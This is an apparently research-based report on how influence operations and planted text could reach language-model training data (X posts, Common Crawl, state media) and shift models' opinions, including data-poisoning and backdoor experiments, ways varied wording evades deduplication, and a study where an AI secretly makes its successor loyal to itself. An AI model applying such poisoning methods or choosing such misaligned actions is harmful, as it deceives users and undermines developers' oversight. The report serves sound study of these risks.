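Deduplication multiplies $k$ by $u_o/u_p$, where $u_o$ is the fraction of the operation's posts that survive it and $u_p$ is the fraction of ordinary posts that do. Suppose an operation posts every message 50 times, deduplication keeps one copy of each, and 90% of ordinary posts survive. The ratio is then 0.02/0.9, or about 0.02. If a language model words each post differently, nearly all of the operation's posts survive, and the ratio is about 1.1.

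Language filters estimate which language a document is in. Dolma 3 keeps documents that a classifier scores as more than 65% likely to be English and that contain at least two very common words, such as "the" or "of". A short post gives the classifier little text to assess, and a post consisting of a name, a hashtag and a link may contain no common words. Grok's developer reports substantial training data in many languages, so it probably does not discard posts just because they aren't in English. This matters for smaller languages, which have less genuine text to dilute the operation's posts. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about comments on websites.

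Quality classifiers score how closely a document resembles text the developer considers good, often encyclopedia articles or educational material. They do not check facts. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. A classifier of this kind would tend to give higher scores to posts with complete, well-formed sentences, whoever wrote them.

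Developers who want social media text can also build filters for it. *RedOne* (2025), which presents a model for social networking services, used rules to find errors such as stray HTML tags and repetitive sentences, and a small language model to judge coherence and tone. The final training set had 20 billion tokens, about as much text as X produces in two to four days. Posts that an operation writes with a language model would easily pass a coherence test.

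Large developers may also come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) eventually predicted new text best when trained on the unfiltered pages. A model with 15 million parameters still did better with several of the filtered datasets. If the pattern holds for models the size of Grok, a developer with enough computing power has less reason to discard doubtful text. The result concerns only how well the models predict text, though, and a model can predict text well while also picking up the opinions in it.

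### From a web comment to a training set

HALFLIFE, Graf and colleagues' method for estimating how often planted comments reach a training set, multiplies the chances that a page has comments, that they survive its conversion to plain text and that the page passes the filters. The result is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%.$$

For the first figure, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments with question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, that stood in for an attacker's text. They did this in their own copies of the pages, not on live websites. They then ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to strip out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the inserted comments remained.

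The third figure combines several of Dolma 3's filters. Of the pages with comments, 28.8% passed the heuristic rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5% of the original pages. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because it compares whole pages and the comments were on different pages, so it would probably also miss a thousand identical comments posted under different articles.

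The 0.13% is the chance of success on a randomly chosen page, so an operator would have to try every page in the archive to get text into 0.13% of them. This may be an overestimate, because some pages with comments do not let strangers add one. In a related count by the same researchers, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, and including only those pages would lower the chance to 0.03%.

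Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. That comparison overstates the comments' importance, because each comment adds only a few dozen words to a page someone else wrote, while a Wikipedia page is entirely Wikipedia's text. The comments' share of tokens would therefore be much smaller.

Another of their results is more useful for estimating $k$. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the attacker's text. The ratio is 0.76, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. They also had GPT-4.1 redraft comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. Both results make sense if filtering depends mainly on the rest of the page.

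The researchers also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Websites usually load advertisements with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's software does not run it. Buying advertisements would therefore not get an operator's text into Common Crawl.

### What rewriting keeps

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 300 pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time. Each page contained a claim that one company or product was better than a rival, and 65.3% still contained the claim after rewriting.

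Rewriting removes only about a third of slanted claims but most of the triggers meant to plant a backdoor. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer a trigger with nonsense, survived in 1.2% of pages. In another test, the trigger for harmful answers survived in 6.7% of pages, although the content of the answers survived in 70%.

Rewriting could make the remaining claims more effective, because it moves a slogan from an angry thread into encyclopedic prose. Graf and colleagues did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so this is only a possibility. SpacexAI trains on text generated by its own models, including Grok 4.3, but has not disclosed whether that text includes rewritten X posts.

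### Propaganda in Common Crawl

Common Crawl contains text from real influence operations. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single release, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

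DFRLab says this material will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The network's share of pages on those subjects must be much higher than 0.002%, but DFRLab did not measure it. It also could not test the effect on a model, because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

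DFRLab could test older material, by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The results varied:

| Source | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT, a Russian state broadcaster: a January 2023 article alleging US–Ukrainian biolabs | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Nearly the whole article, word for word |
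| Doppelgänger, a Russian operation: its "Reliable Russian News" site | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms: articles | Pages without article text, in those checked | Nothing |
| Glassbridge: press releases | Full text | One release nearly word for word, and firms' contact details |

Glassbridge's websites load its articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl did not capture them. It missed the advertisements for the same reason. It did capture the press releases, which were in the pages' HTML.

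The RT result is strong evidence that the model was trained on the article, since it could hardly have produced the same wording by chance. It does not show that the text came through Common Crawl, because other websites may have copied the article, or that the model treats the claim as true. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab correctly concludes that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a page was used in training, and Meta's filters may well have removed those pages. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Meta could have trained on thousands of different Doppelgänger articles, once each, without the model being able to reproduce any of them. The model's failure to reproduce them is therefore weak evidence that $k$ was zero.

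### From web pages to posts on X

Posts avoid the first two obstacles in HALFLIFE when the model's developer owns the platform. Anyone with an account can post on X, and SpacexAI can take the text directly from X instead of extracting it from web pages. This removes the factors of 0.034 and 0.719, which together reduce the chance of inclusion 41-fold. If the remaining figure stayed the same, 5.5% of an operation's posts would reach the training set.

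Dolma 3's filtering results probably do not carry over to Grok's training on X posts. Dolma 3 filtered comments together with the article above them, whereas an X post would have to pass alone or with its thread. Dolma 3's English filter also removed more than half of the pages that reached it, but Grok trains on many languages. And a developer that wants to train on X posts will choose filters that let enough of them through.

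In any case, a low pass rate for everyone's posts reduces $s$, not $k$. Only differences between the operation's posts and ordinary ones affect $k$:

$$k = a \times \frac{1}{1-o} \times \frac{u_o}{u_p} \times \frac{q_o}{q_p}$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the operation's posts that are still online when the developer copies the data, $q_o$ is the fraction of the operation's posts that pass the remaining filters, and $q_p$ is the fraction of ordinary posts that pass them. The formula assumes that X deletes few ordinary posts.

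For a rough calculation, suppose that 10% of ordinary posts come from people who have opted out, that 90% of the rest survive deduplication, and that $q_o/q_p$ is 0.76, as in Graf and colleagues' comparison. In the NATO centre's test, 43% of the fake engagement bought on X was still online after four weeks, which gives a realistic value for $a$. The results are then:

| Kind of operation | $k$ |
|---|---|
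| Every message posted 50 times in identical form | 0.02 |
| Every post worded differently, 43% still online | 0.4 |
| Every post worded differently, all still online | 0.9 |

In the first row, it hardly matters whether X deletes some of the posts. If 43% are still online, about 21 of the 50 copies remain, and deduplication leaves one copy whether it starts with 21 or 50. Including $a$ would count the same loss twice, so the calculation for that row leaves it out.

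An operation that varies its wording gets roughly 20 to 50 times as much text into training as one that copies and pastes the same number of posts. Recent operations can use a language model to vary the wording, so 0.4 to 0.9 is a better guess than 0.02 for the fraction of their text that survives filtering. That guess doesn't hold if SpacexAI also removes posts by suspended X accounts, including posts it collected before the suspension.

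## How far training on slanted text shifts a model's opinions

How far a given dose of slanted text shifts a model's opinions depends first on $f(d)$, the base model's response. Some researchers have measured this response by planting a known amount of slanted text in a model's training data, but their models are far smaller than Grok and the text covers subjects like printers and aircraft. Others have looked for the effects of real propaganda, mainly Chinese state media, on the large commercial models behind widely used chatbots. These studies cover politics, but only the companies that trained the models know the dose.

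### Scoring a preference

A small base model often can't give a usable answer to a question, so researchers compare the probabilities of two ready-made answers instead, as Graf and colleagues did by swapping "Boeing" and "Airbus". The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

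$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The model prefers Boeing on this question if the pro-Boeing answer is the more probable of the two. Over $M$ questions, the preference score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[P(a_j^{+} \mid q_j) > P(a_j^{-} \mid q_j)\right]$$

where $a_j^{+}$ is the answer that favours the planted side, $a_j^{-}$ is the swapped copy, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model with no leaning scores about 50%.

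The score measures how often a model favours one side, not how strongly, so a model that barely favours Boeing on every question scores 100%. It also covers only sentences that the researchers supplied. A model that assigns a higher probability to a pro-Boeing sentence than to its mirror image may still not write such a sentence when a user asks about airlines.

### An early test with 100 planted preferences

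*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of score in the first experiment to plant preferences during pretraining. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted text. This text promoted 50 arbitrary product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 factual errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, the researchers generated 50 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 10 for the test.

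The researchers then turned the models into assistants using supervised fine-tuning, which trained them on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation, which trained them to make better answers more probable than worse ones. The assistants still favoured the planted side more often than assistants pretrained on clean data did. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave wrong areas for both.

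Zhang and colleagues tested preferences at only one dose, 0.1% of the training tokens, though each of the 100 comparisons had only about 0.001% if they shared the planted text equally. They also found that a total dose of 0.001% was enough to leave an effect after post-training, but that result is for a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The researchers formatted the planted text as chats between a user and an assistant to make the effects more likely to survive post-training, and few social media posts resemble such chats.

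### Five model sizes and three doses

Graf and colleagues varied the amount of slanted text in a model's training data. The text promoted Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with slanted answers, planted 40 of them in ordinary web text from Dolma 3 and kept the other 20 for testing. They trained a separate model for each combination of pair, model size and amount of slanted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 52 billion tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on conversations with no planted text.

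The table shows how many percentage points the preference score rose compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of rivals:

| Parameters | Base model, dose 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
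| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The clean base model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5%, so it had almost no leaning. One planted token in 100,000 raised the score to 63.7%, and one in 1,000 raised it to 71.5%. The model trained on the highest share of planted text still favoured the rival company more than a quarter of the time.

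The shift in opinion is far from proportional to the amount of planted text. At 1.3 billion parameters, ten times as much planted text added 7.5 points to the score, and another tenfold increase added only 0.3. This may be partly because the planted text contained so few ideas. The 40 texts are about 60 tokens each, so filling 0.001% of the largest training set took about 200 copies of each text, and filling 0.1% took about 20,000. After thousands of copies, a model has little left to learn from another one. An operation that kept giving new reasons to prefer Boeing might push the score higher before it levelled off. But if an operation really posted 40 messages 20,000 times each, a developer who deduplicated individual posts would remove nearly all of them.

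Most real operations would supply less than 0.001% of a large model's training tokens. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 200 million tokens, or nearly 6 million posts of 35 tokens each. The experiment didn't test smaller doses, but its results suggest a rough range for their effect. A dose of 0.0001% would move the largest base model by 1.1 points if the shift is proportional to the dose below 0.001%, or by 3.7 points if the trend between 0.001% and 0.01% continues downwards.

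### What remained after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. In the smallest model, retention ($r$) was between 40% and 60%, depending on the dose. In the largest it was 21% at the lowest dose, 18% at the middle one and 14% at the highest. (Graf and colleagues' own summary, "under 15%" for the two largest sizes, is for the highest dose only.)

Noise matters when the shifts are this small, because each score comes from only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals. Fine-tuned models with 709 million parameters shifted less at the highest dose than at the lowest, which makes no sense as an effect of the planted text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. The differences between them are probably meaningless, but all three are positive, which suggests that a small effect remained.

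The form of the planted text also mattered. The table shows results for text labelled "User" and "Assistant". The researchers also tried the labels "Q" and "A", and text with no labels, all at the 0.1% dose. In base models the form made little difference, and unlabelled text shifted the score by 17 to 20 points at every size. After fine-tuning, the shift from unlabelled text was still 9.0 points at 65 million parameters, but 0.1 points at 709 million and −0.3 at 1.3 billion. For text labelled "Q" and "A", a shift of 2.2 points remained after fine-tuning at the largest size.

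Unlabelled text is the closest of the three to social media posts, so its result of −0.3 points is the most relevant to an operation on X. But each unlabelled text was a question followed by its answer, while a typical post states an opinion with no question before it. Opinions stated that way might carry over to a chatbot's answers even less well.

Some of the apparent loss may come from how the researchers ran the test. They tested each base model in the same format as its planted text, which made the preference as easy as possible to find, but they tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. The drop therefore combines the effect of fine-tuning with any effect of switching to an unfamiliar format. Testing the base models in a different format from the one they trained on would separate the two.

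It's also unclear whether retention keeps falling as models grow. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, planted preferences survived two stages of post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they saw no clear effect of model size. But their larger models had relatively short pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 for Graf and colleagues' models.

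### Share of the text or number of copies

Graf and colleagues' results partly contradict the idea that a shift in opinion depends on the planted text's share of the training set. Their larger models trained on more text, so the same share contained more planted tokens. It is therefore possible to pair a smaller and a larger model that trained on about the same amount of planted text, although its share was ten times lower in the larger one:

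| Planted tokens | Smaller base model | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 65 million parameters at 0.01%: 9.5 points | 709 million at 0.001%: 11.1 points |
| about 0.6 million | 150 million at 0.01%: 16.0 points | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: 11.2 points |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million at 0.1%: 18.6 points | 709 million at 0.01%: 17.6 points |
| about 6 million | 150 million at 0.1%: 20.1 points | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: 18.7 points |

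In three of the four rows, the two shifts differ by less than two points, despite the tenfold difference in dilution. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each copy, which makes up for the extra ordinary text. Another is that the ordinary text contained little to counteract the slant. Even 52 billion tokens would include few questions and answers about whether Boeing has better after-sales support than Airbus.

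If either explanation also holds for much larger models, applying the percentages from the 1.3-billion-parameter model to Grok would underestimate the shift in the base model. At the same 0.001%, a training set of 20 trillion tokens contains nearly 400 times as many planted tokens.

### Why 250 documents are not 250 posts

Experiments on backdoors showed even more clearly that the number of planted documents mattered. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, each with a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

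The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the lowest share Graf and colleagues tested. The researchers found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it when they fine-tuned an assistant to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Using a hundred times as many clean examples made little difference.

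Results from 250 planted documents don't show that 250 posts on X can change what a model says about a politician, partly because posts are much shorter. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, the same as 12,000 posts of 35 tokens each. At that length, 250 posts would contain fewer than 9,000 tokens. The smallest amount that Graf and colleagues planted was about three times that, and it moved a tiny model by 3 points.

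Competition is a bigger problem, because a politician's name, unlike a rare trigger, appears in a great many other texts. Imagine a model that simply reproduces the balance of opinion in its training data. If $N_g$ genuine texts discuss a question, a fraction $g$ of them favour one side, and an operation adds $N_o$ texts that all favour that side, the model's leaning moves by

$$(1-g) \times \frac{N_o}{N_o+N_g}.$$

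If genuine opinion is evenly split and the operation adds 250 texts, the leaning moves by 10 percentage points when there are 1,000 genuine texts on the question, and by about 0.01 points when there are a million. If there are no genuine texts, as with a trigger, the operation's texts alone determine the answer.

Real models generalise from related text rather than just counting, and the models that Graf and colleagues trained on many planted texts stopped at about 72%, even though those texts must have far outnumbered genuine ones about the same comparisons. The argument from competition is also an inference, because Souly and colleagues did not test opinions and Graf and colleagues did not test a subject that millions of people have already written about. Still, the formula shows that a small operation could have the most effect on subjects with few genuine texts, such as a little-known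 company.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold even for all backdoors, because Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours. They note that more complex ones might need more. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training.

### Chinese state media in training data

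The largest body of evidence on political opinions comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which combines six studies, five of them about China. The studies examine what the researchers call state-coordinated media. Real newspapers and an official app publish this material, not coordinated inauthentic accounts. But when a commercial newspaper prints an article that the government scripted, readers don't learn who wrote it, just as they don't with inauthentic accounts.

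Study 1 measured how much of this material is in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. The researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents by counting shared sequences of five words. A document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). Human coders checked pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86% to 95% of them involved copying.

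More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. It was highest for plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee, where the state's share was about 15 times its share of all Chinese-language documents.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a filter that blocked official sites would have missed most of the copies. The copies had also survived CulturaX's deduplication, probably because they were passages inside longer pages. A page can match without supporting the government, for example if it quotes a long official statement to criticise it.

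Commercial companies don't publish their training data, so in study 2 the researchers tested whether models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of this media and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation was nearly the same as the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases and did no better on the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the companies trained on the material, but not that the models' answers reflect its views.

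### Further training on scripted news

In Study 3, Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. Each run used one of three kinds of document: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or a random sample of Chinese web pages that did not match state-coordinated media. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

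After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, a model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. GPT-4o judged this by comparing each answer with one from a version of the model that had no extra pretraining.

That figure is a pairwise win rate, where 50% means no difference. It does not mean that 80% of the answers praised the government or that the model's opinion moved by 80 points. The win rate could reach 100% even if training made every answer only slightly more favourable. It also can't be compared directly with Graf and colleagues' scores, which measure which of two rivals a single model prefers.

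All three kinds of text raised the win rate, including the random web pages, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese rather than from government scripting. Chinese web pages may be more favourable to China on average than the English ones that dominated Llama 2's training, even when nobody from the government wrote them. The scripted news produced the largest increase, and the difference between that increase and those from the other two kinds of text is the effect of the scripts themselves.

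The models' answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", suggest that slanted training text can shift a model's opinions substantially. The original model and the one trained on 64,000 extra web pages both answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy. The model trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but described a hybrid system.

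Training on scripted news also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. It was smaller in Korean, and English answers also changed. So slanted text in one language can affect users of another, and an operation that posts mostly in Russian, like the Internet Research Agency's, could affect more than Russian speakers.

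The experiment gives no usable value for $f(d)$, because the model trained on the scripted articles in one uninterrupted block at the very end of its pretraining, rather than as a small share of a mixed training set. Text from late in training tends to have more influence than earlier text. Llama 2's earlier training also included little Chinese text to offset the articles. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

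### The same question in two languages

If a model draws mostly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media in that text should make its Chinese answers more favourable to China than its English ones. Study 4 tested this on commercial models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants rated the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on average. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

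The gap appeared in all four models tested when a language model judged their answers to a larger set of 828 questions, and it was wider in the larger models. In comparisons about China, the judge chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for its GPT-4o. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

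Study 5 repeated the comparison with questions from real people. The researchers took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political prompts from WildChat, 30% sought information or opinions and half asked for help producing text, such as school essays, so slanted text from a model can end up in a document that someone else reads.

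The gap between languages fits the theory that state media influences models, but it has other possible explanations. Chinese writers may describe their country more favourably without being told to, or the companies may have used mostly English examples when training their models to be balanced.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In Study 6, the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They chose these countries so that foreign media would have less influence on the text available in each language. They asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

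For countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, so it isn't explained by some languages producing more positive answers about every country.

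This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from free ones in wealth, how much their citizens write online and how those citizens see their leaders, and no one can assign press freedom at random. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any other single cause. The Llama experiment is the only one in which they controlled the training text, so it is the strongest evidence that such text can change a model's political answers.

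An institution is likely to influence a model most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few other countries use and that has little training data. Consistent phrasing creates a tradeoff for operators of fake accounts, because repeating the same phrases helps a model learn them but also makes deduplication more likely to remove the posts.

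### Newer models

The main results of the *Nature* study come from models the companies have since replaced, so the researchers reran studies 2, 4 and 6 on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Unlike the original study, the rerun left out every question a model refused to answer in either language. This removed nearly a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, so their results cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

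*Cross-National Audit* found that the link with press freedom also persisted. In *Memorization Evidence*, newer models completed more of the state-media phrases than older ones. Part of that increase may come from a change in method, because only the newer models were instructed to continue the text directly without comment. The researchers did not repeat the Llama training experiment on the newest models.

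Comparing a model's answers between languages can understate its slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly favourable to China, and its Chinese answers won only 59% of the comparisons with them. In *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times the average model's. An operation that posted about American politics in English could slant a model's answers the same way in every language, and a comparison between languages would not reveal it.

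SpacexAI used text generated by Grok 4.3 to train its successors. If that text included favourable answers about the Chinese government, the newer models could have learned to give similar answers without any further propaganda on X.

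## Whether dispositions shift and whether the effect survives post-training

A post expresses an opinion and also shows how its author treats other people and handles facts. A model trained on an operation's posts might therefore pick up those habits as well as the opinion, and the habits would show even on subjects the operation never mentioned. Researchers have shifted models' dispositions through training text, but the kind or amount of text was very different from what an operation could supply.

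### What operations post

*Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) analysed 25 million tweets from seven campaigns that Twitter had linked to governments, including the Internet Research Agency's. A language model identified 5,457 cases of hostility. Half attacked people for their religion, ethnicity or another identity, 30% attacked parties and politicians, and 20% attacked states and their foreign policy. The mix varied widely between campaigns. Attacks on identity made up 61% of the Internet Research Agency's hostile posts but only 4% of those from one Venezuelan campaign.

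Most posts were not hostile. Ferrara also checked Internet Research Agency posts that contained hostile cues and likely targets, and confirmed hostility in only 5% to 17% of those from accounts built to provoke and about 1% of those from accounts posing as news feeds. In random samples, dehumanising or inciting attacks on identity groups exceeded a trivial rate in only one of the seven campaigns, where they made up at least 1.6% of tweets.

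The text an operation posts is therefore mostly partisan argument, news and filler, with some abuse. Training on this mix is less likely to make a model generally hostile than training on abuse alone.

### Further training on posts from X

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest in form, reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued pretraining finished assistants on real X posts from 2021 to 2023, then repeated a short round of instruction training. "Junk" posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts were over 100 tokens long and had none of these. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens, roughly what X's users write in 20 seconds.

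The researchers trained four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. For one, Llama 3 8B, they also varied the proportion of junk:

| Test (scores from 0 to 100) | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
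| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

The personality scores come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test about what the model would do in everyday situations. They measure the model's answers and don't establish whether it has a personality in the human sense.

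At 20% junk, every score in the table is within one point of the score for control posts alone. The Chinese government's programme made up a far smaller share, about 0.2% of commercial posts. Training on the control posts alone had a much larger effect, raising the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. Late training on any posts from X seems to matter more here than a modest change in the mix of posts. But the personality scores are erratic, and psychopathy was lower at 50% junk than at 0%.

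Xing and colleagues chose posts by popularity and length, not by who wrote them. Most posts from fake accounts are short but unpopular, so a separate comparison in which only length differed is more relevant. Short posts lowered the science score by 10 points compared with long ones, and raised the risk of following harmful instructions from 61.2 to 89.8. These figures are for training text made up entirely of short posts, and they suggest that X posts in general are a problem as training material, which an operation would worsen only slightly.

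### How training text portrays AI

A model might also learn how to behave from descriptions of systems like itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

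The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one choice, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The score is the percentage of choices in which the model picked the misaligned action, meaning the one that goes against its developers' intentions.

The timing of the documents mattered a great deal. Some models saw them throughout training, at about 1% of tokens. Others saw a tenth as many, either at 1% of the last 50 billion tokens or as half of a final billion. The table shows how far each change moved the score, compared with a model trained on ordinary data:

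| Change to the training text | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after post-training (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaving badly, throughout | +6.1 | −8.0 | reversed |
| AI behaving badly, last 50 billion tokens | +22.5 | +9.7 | 43% |
| AI behaving badly, final billion | +28.8 | +10.8 | 38% |
| AI behaving well, throughout | −35.5 | −21.7 | 61% |
| AI behaving well, last 50 billion tokens | −38.7 | −10.7 | 28% |
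| AI behaving well, final billion | −43.8 | −19.7 | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | −13.8 | −4.1 | 30% |

The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time before post-training and 34.9% after. The post-training results come from tests with no system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation). Adding one changes retention considerably, and for late documents about bad behaviour, retention ranges from 23% to 43% across the four prompts tested.

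This is good evidence that pretraining text can change a tendency across many situations. The documents about bad behaviour added late in training also raised the score on questions from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write any documents, although the documents that were spread throughout training did not.

The effect was mostly limited to conduct in such dilemmas. Scores for ordinary personality traits barely differed between the base models, and post-training removed most of the differences in narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Stories with kindly AI companions did little to improve the misalignment score, even when they made up 1% to 2% of the last stage of pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories devote too many tokens to plot and scenery, or that their situations were too unlike those in the test.

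An operation's posts would resemble these documents even less than the stories did. The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the main test, and each document explained what the AI did and why. The network that X exposed in August posted about AI data centres, but it discussed electricity bills rather than how AI systems behave. An operation also could not match the amount of text, because one per cent of a 20-trillion-token training set would take nearly 6 billion posts.

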